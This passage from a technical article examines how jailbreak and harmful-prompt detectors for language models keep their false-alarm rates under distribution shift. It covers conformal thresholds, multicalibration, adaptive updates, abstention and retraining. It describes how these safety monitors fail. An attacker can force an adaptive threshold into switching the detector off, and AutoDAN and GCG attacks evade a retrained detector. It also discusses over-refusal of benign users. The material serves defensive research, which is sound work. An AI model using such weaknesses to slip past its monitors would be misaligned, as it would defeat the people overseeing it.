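With a 1% target, the fit penalizes a score above the threshold 99 times as much as one equally far below it, so the best fit leaves about 1% of scores above. At the minimum, slightly changing any one adjustment doesn't improve the fit, so the share above the threshold must also be about 1% within each group. The fit includes the new prompt alongside the calibration prompts, which makes the guarantee exact for finite samples.

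For a detector whose scores have no ties, the result for each group *G* is

$$\alpha - \frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(G)} \;\le\; \text{FPR}_G \;\le\; \alpha$$

where |𝒢| is the number of groups, *n* the number of calibration prompts and *P(G)* the group's share of them. With three groups and 1,000 prompts, the FPR on general prompts lies between 0.63% and 1%. For borderline prompts the lower limit is negative, so the detector may flag none of them. A version that randomizes some decisions brings every group to exactly 1%, but it doesn't supply the missing information about borderline scores.

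The same theorem covers shifts that don't follow categories. The developer chooses a family of functions, and the guarantee holds for any deployment traffic whose importance weights belong to that family. For example, if the family includes functions of prompt length, the threshold can vary with length, which gives some protection if users start pasting in whole documents.

Gibbs and colleagues note that exact guarantees for every individual prompt are impossible without assumptions about the data, so the family can't include every possible shift. If the threshold function has more free parameters than there are calibration prompts, it can fit every calibration score exactly, and the detector flags nothing. For very flexible families, they penalize complexity and estimate how far each shift will push the error rate from its target. A developer can use these estimates to see where the threshold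 is unreliable, but only for shifts the developer thinks to check.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports two practical drawbacks of this one. Its prediction sets were much larger than optimal in the paper's experiments, which for a detector would mean an unnecessarily high threshold. It also has to compute a new threshold for each prompt, which adds computation.

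### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 for scores that serve as probabilities. It requires the score to be right within every group at every level, up to a small error ε:

$$\big|\,P(\text{harmful} \mid p(x) = v,\; x \in G) - v\,\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } G \text{ and } v$$

An algorithm can multicalibrate a detector by finding a group and a score level where the predictions are off, correcting them, and repeating until it finds no more. In the earlier example, where medical and fraud prompts all scored 0.7, a multicalibrated detector would score medical prompts about 0.5 and fraud prompts about 0.9. Those scores would remain correct if nine out of ten prompts were medical.

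The groups may overlap, but every group needs labeled prompts at every score level. Twenty separate groups with ten levels each make 200 combinations, so 100 labeled prompts for each would require 20,000 in total. High scores are rare among benign prompts and low scores are rare among attacks, so it would be very hard to find enough prompts for some combinations.

Multicalibration also fails if the prevalence within a group changes. If harmful medical requests double while benign ones stay the same, a medical score of 0.5 then corresponds to a 67% probability of harm. Thresholds set separately on each category's benign prompts would keep their FPR in this case. A multicalibrated score doesn't guarantee any particular FPR, and the same cut-off will usually give different FPRs in different categories.

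### Should every category have the same false-positive rate?

An equal FPR in every category can mean treating equally risky prompts differently. In an earlier example, 1% of security and medical prompts were harmful, compared with 0.05% of all others. If a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% in both groups, about 48% of its flags on security and medical prompts are correct, but only 4% of those on other prompts.

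The difference also affects individual decisions. Suppose that in both groups, a score at the threshold is 15 times as common among harmful prompts as among benign ones. A prompt at the threshold then has a 13% chance of being harmful if it is about security or medicine, and a 0.7% chance otherwise. The system therefore blocks an ordinary question with a 1% chance of being harmful but lets through a security question with a 10% chance.

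Better tuning can't remove this conflict. Chouldechova, who studied risk scores for criminal defendants, rearranged the definition of precision to give

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same TPR and precision, the ratio of their FPRs equals the ratio of their prevalence odds, which is about 20 in this example. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for the scores themselves. If a score is calibrated within each group, the groups can't have both the same average score for harmful cases and the same average score for harmless cases, unless prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect.

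Which property to give up depends on the costs of the two errors. Blocking a prompt with probability *p* of harm reduces the expected cost if

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the cut-off is 5%. When these harms are the same in every category, a single cut-off on an accurate probability minimizes the total harm, and security users will face more false alarms than others.

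But some errors often do more harm than others. Missing a request for help with a weapon is worse than missing a request for a rude joke, which is a reason for a lower cut-off on weapons. A nurse may tolerate one refusal in a hundred but give up on the product at one in seven, so the harm from false alarms can grow faster than their number. If categories follow language or profession, unequal FPRs also mean that some groups of people are wrongly refused more often than others. Limiting the FPR in each category is a reasonable way to keep false alarms from concentrating like this, even if it doesn't minimize total harm. Such a limit is also easier to maintain than a probability cut-off when the mix is unknown, because a probability cut-off requires the current prevalence in each category.

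### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Gibbs and Candès take a different approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Instead of preparing for possible mixes, their method corrects the threshold after each error. Applied to benign prompts, it sets the threshold at the 1 − α*_t* quantile of the calibration scores and updates α*_t* after each prompt:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

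Here err*_t* is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 1% target and γ = 0.005, a false alarm lowers α*_t* by 0.495 percentage points, which raises the threshold. Each benign prompt that passes raises α*_t* by 0.005 points, so it takes 99 of them to reverse the drop from one false alarm.

Adding up the updates over *T* prompts gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

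If α*_t* falls below zero, the threshold becomes infinite and false alarms stop until α*_t* recovers, so α*_t* can never fall below −γ. Starting from α₁ = 1%, the number of false alarms in *T* benign prompts can exceed 1% of *T* by at most three, however the traffic changes. In 10,000 benign prompts, there can be at most 103 false alarms.

This limit is so strict because the method can switch the detector off. After three false alarms in quick succession, α*_t* is about −0.5%, and the detector flags nothing and lets attacks through until about 97 benign prompts have passed. An attacker could cause this by first sending harmless prompts that look dangerous. A step size of 0.0005 makes a shutdown less likely but allows up to 21 excess false alarms. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that the method adapts slowly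 if the step is too small, and lists several later variants that address the choice of step size.

The update requires knowing which prompts are benign. If attacks are rare, people need to review only the flagged prompts, as in an audit. The threshold lags behind changes in traffic by the length of the review. If reviewers mistake attacks for false alarms, the threshold rises and lets more attacks through.

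*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. Both guarantees allow a high FPR on borderline prompts as long as the overall rate meets the target. The developer could run the update separately for each category, but rare categories would adjust slowly because they provide few labels.

### Abstaining when the system is unsure

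A system can also decline to decide and pass the prompt to a person or a larger model. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of abstention on language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to sort a bank customer's message into one of 77 types of request. The experiment tests thresholds under several kinds of shift, although the models are not safety detectors.

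The researchers trained a second score to predict when the model would be wrong. They then tested possible thresholds on separate labeled calibration data, from strictest to most permissive. A threshold passed if the upper confidence limit on the error rate among answered inputs was below the target, and testing stopped at the first failure. This procedure gives 90% confidence that the error rate is below the target for inputs like the calibration data, but no guarantee for new kinds of input.

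The table shows results for a 10% error target on nine shifted test sets. Each model had three training runs, which gives 27 tests per model. A violation is a test in which the error rate exceeded 10%.

| Rule for answering | Answered, 0.6B model | Violations | Answered, 4B model | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own top probability, one threshold | 43.4% | 15 | 55.5% | 5 |
| Conformal set contains one option | 53.6% | 14 | 73.8% | 9 |
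| SHIFT-JEV, threshold chosen by type of input | 33.3% | 4 | 60.1% | 6 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, strictest threshold for all | 32.8% | 3 | 52.7% | 2 |

The system measured how far each input lay from known data and used a stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs, but this barely changed the number of violations. Using the strictest threshold for every input gave the fewest violations but lowered coverage by 7.4 percentage points on the larger model. Saeed and colleagues noticed this pattern only after running the experiment and say it still needs to be confirmed.

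SHIFT-JEV had no violations at a 5% target because it answered almost nothing. It answered 0% of shifted inputs on the smaller model and 1.4% on the larger. A 1% target would require far more calibration data. Abstention also fails if the model is confidently wrong. When the researchers removed the correct option, which made every answer wrong, the system still answered about 60% of the time.

Abstention leaves prompts for a person or another model to judge. Human reviewers couldn't handle 40% of a chatbot's traffic. A larger model could, but the developer would have to calibrate its threshold too.

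### Retraining the detector

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examines how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign WildChat prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of a website where users voted on jailbreak templates. The researchers used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would have tried each day, so the timing is partly artificial.

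A detector trained on the first month's prompts initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. The researchers then retrained it every week on all past prompts, with either humans or the previous week's detector labeling the new ones. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught.

| First human-labeled data | FPR | No retraining | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
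|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

With a month of initial labels, retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on human ones. With only a week, the detector's labels were much less useful, and at a 1% FPR they made it slightly worse than no retraining. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about also did slightly worse than not retraining. Because these results compare detectors at the same FPR, they show that retraining kept the ranking good, but not that a threshold chosen in advance would have kept its FPR.

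Self-training works only if new attacks resemble old ones. If the detector misses a new kind of attack, it labels the attack benign and then learns from that label. The retrained detector caught only 9% of prompts from AutoDAN and 12% from GCG, two automated attacks that were absent from its data. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it.

One proposed check for unfamiliar attacks is based on what a prompt does. If a response looks harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and flags it if the responses cover at least five types of harm. This caught 40% of AutoDAN prompts and 59% of GCG prompts. The false positive rate was 1% on the main dataset, so its developers suggest using the check to alert human analysts rather than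 to label training data.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guard model that its developers updated over six rounds. When a new jailbreak or a type of harm not yet covered appears in live traffic, one AI agent writes paired harmful and benign examples, another checks and rebalances them, and a third retrains the guard and chooses the next step. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) instead describes a way to detect attacks from a source unlike several known ones. The method doesn't determine whether the current prompt is a successful jailbreak, so a developer could use an alarm to decide when to investigate but not which prompts to block.

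Every retraining changes the scores, so the developer has to set the threshold again. An update can also damage performance on familiar inputs. SHIFT-JEV accepts an update only if it improves accuracy on new held-out data and lowers accuracy on old data by no more than 5 percentage points. This rule rejected useless updates in every run, but with only 80 held-out examples it also rejected a useful one in all three runs of the larger model. A detector that must keep its false-alarm rate to at most 1% would need a much tighter limit than 5 points, and so a much larger test set.

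### When scores follow the dataset

None of these threshold rules can fix a score that reflects a prompt's source more than its harmfulness. In the leave-one-dataset-out experiment described earlier, Fomin tried seven ways of training probes to work better on unseen datasets. The first six used Llama-3.1-8B and the last used Gemma-3-27B.

| Training remedy | Change in accuracy on unseen datasets (percentage points) |
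|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | −1.75 |
| Weighting datasets by inverse size | −1.0 |
| Weighting datasets by inverse square root of size | −0.5 |
| Balancing attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and benign examples in each dataset | 0.0 |
| Removing 22 dataset-dependent features | +0.7 |

Adversarial training penalizes a detector for using information that would let a second classifier identify which dataset an example came from. It raised accuracy slightly on average, but accuracy rose by 13 points on one dataset and fell by 9 on another. The results also varied between runs, and Fomin did not search exhaustively for better settings.

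Subspace projection removes the 16 directions in the model's activations that best identify the dataset. It raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of prompt injections and lowered it by 34 points on another. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The probe's weights lay partly in the directions that identify the dataset, far more than chance would predict. Fomin concludes that information about the dataset and information about harm overlap, though the experiment doesn't prove that one causes the detector to rely on the other.

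If so, a detector can't simply discard the first kind of information and keep the second. Reweighting and balancing change how much each training example counts, but the detector can still learn to recognize the source of the remaining examples.

No threshold can separate attacks from benign prompts if the detector no longer ranks them correctly. Separate thresholds for each source would help only if all of a source's scores were too high or all were too low. To set these thresholds, the developer would need benign prompts from each source, and has none from a source that first appears after release.
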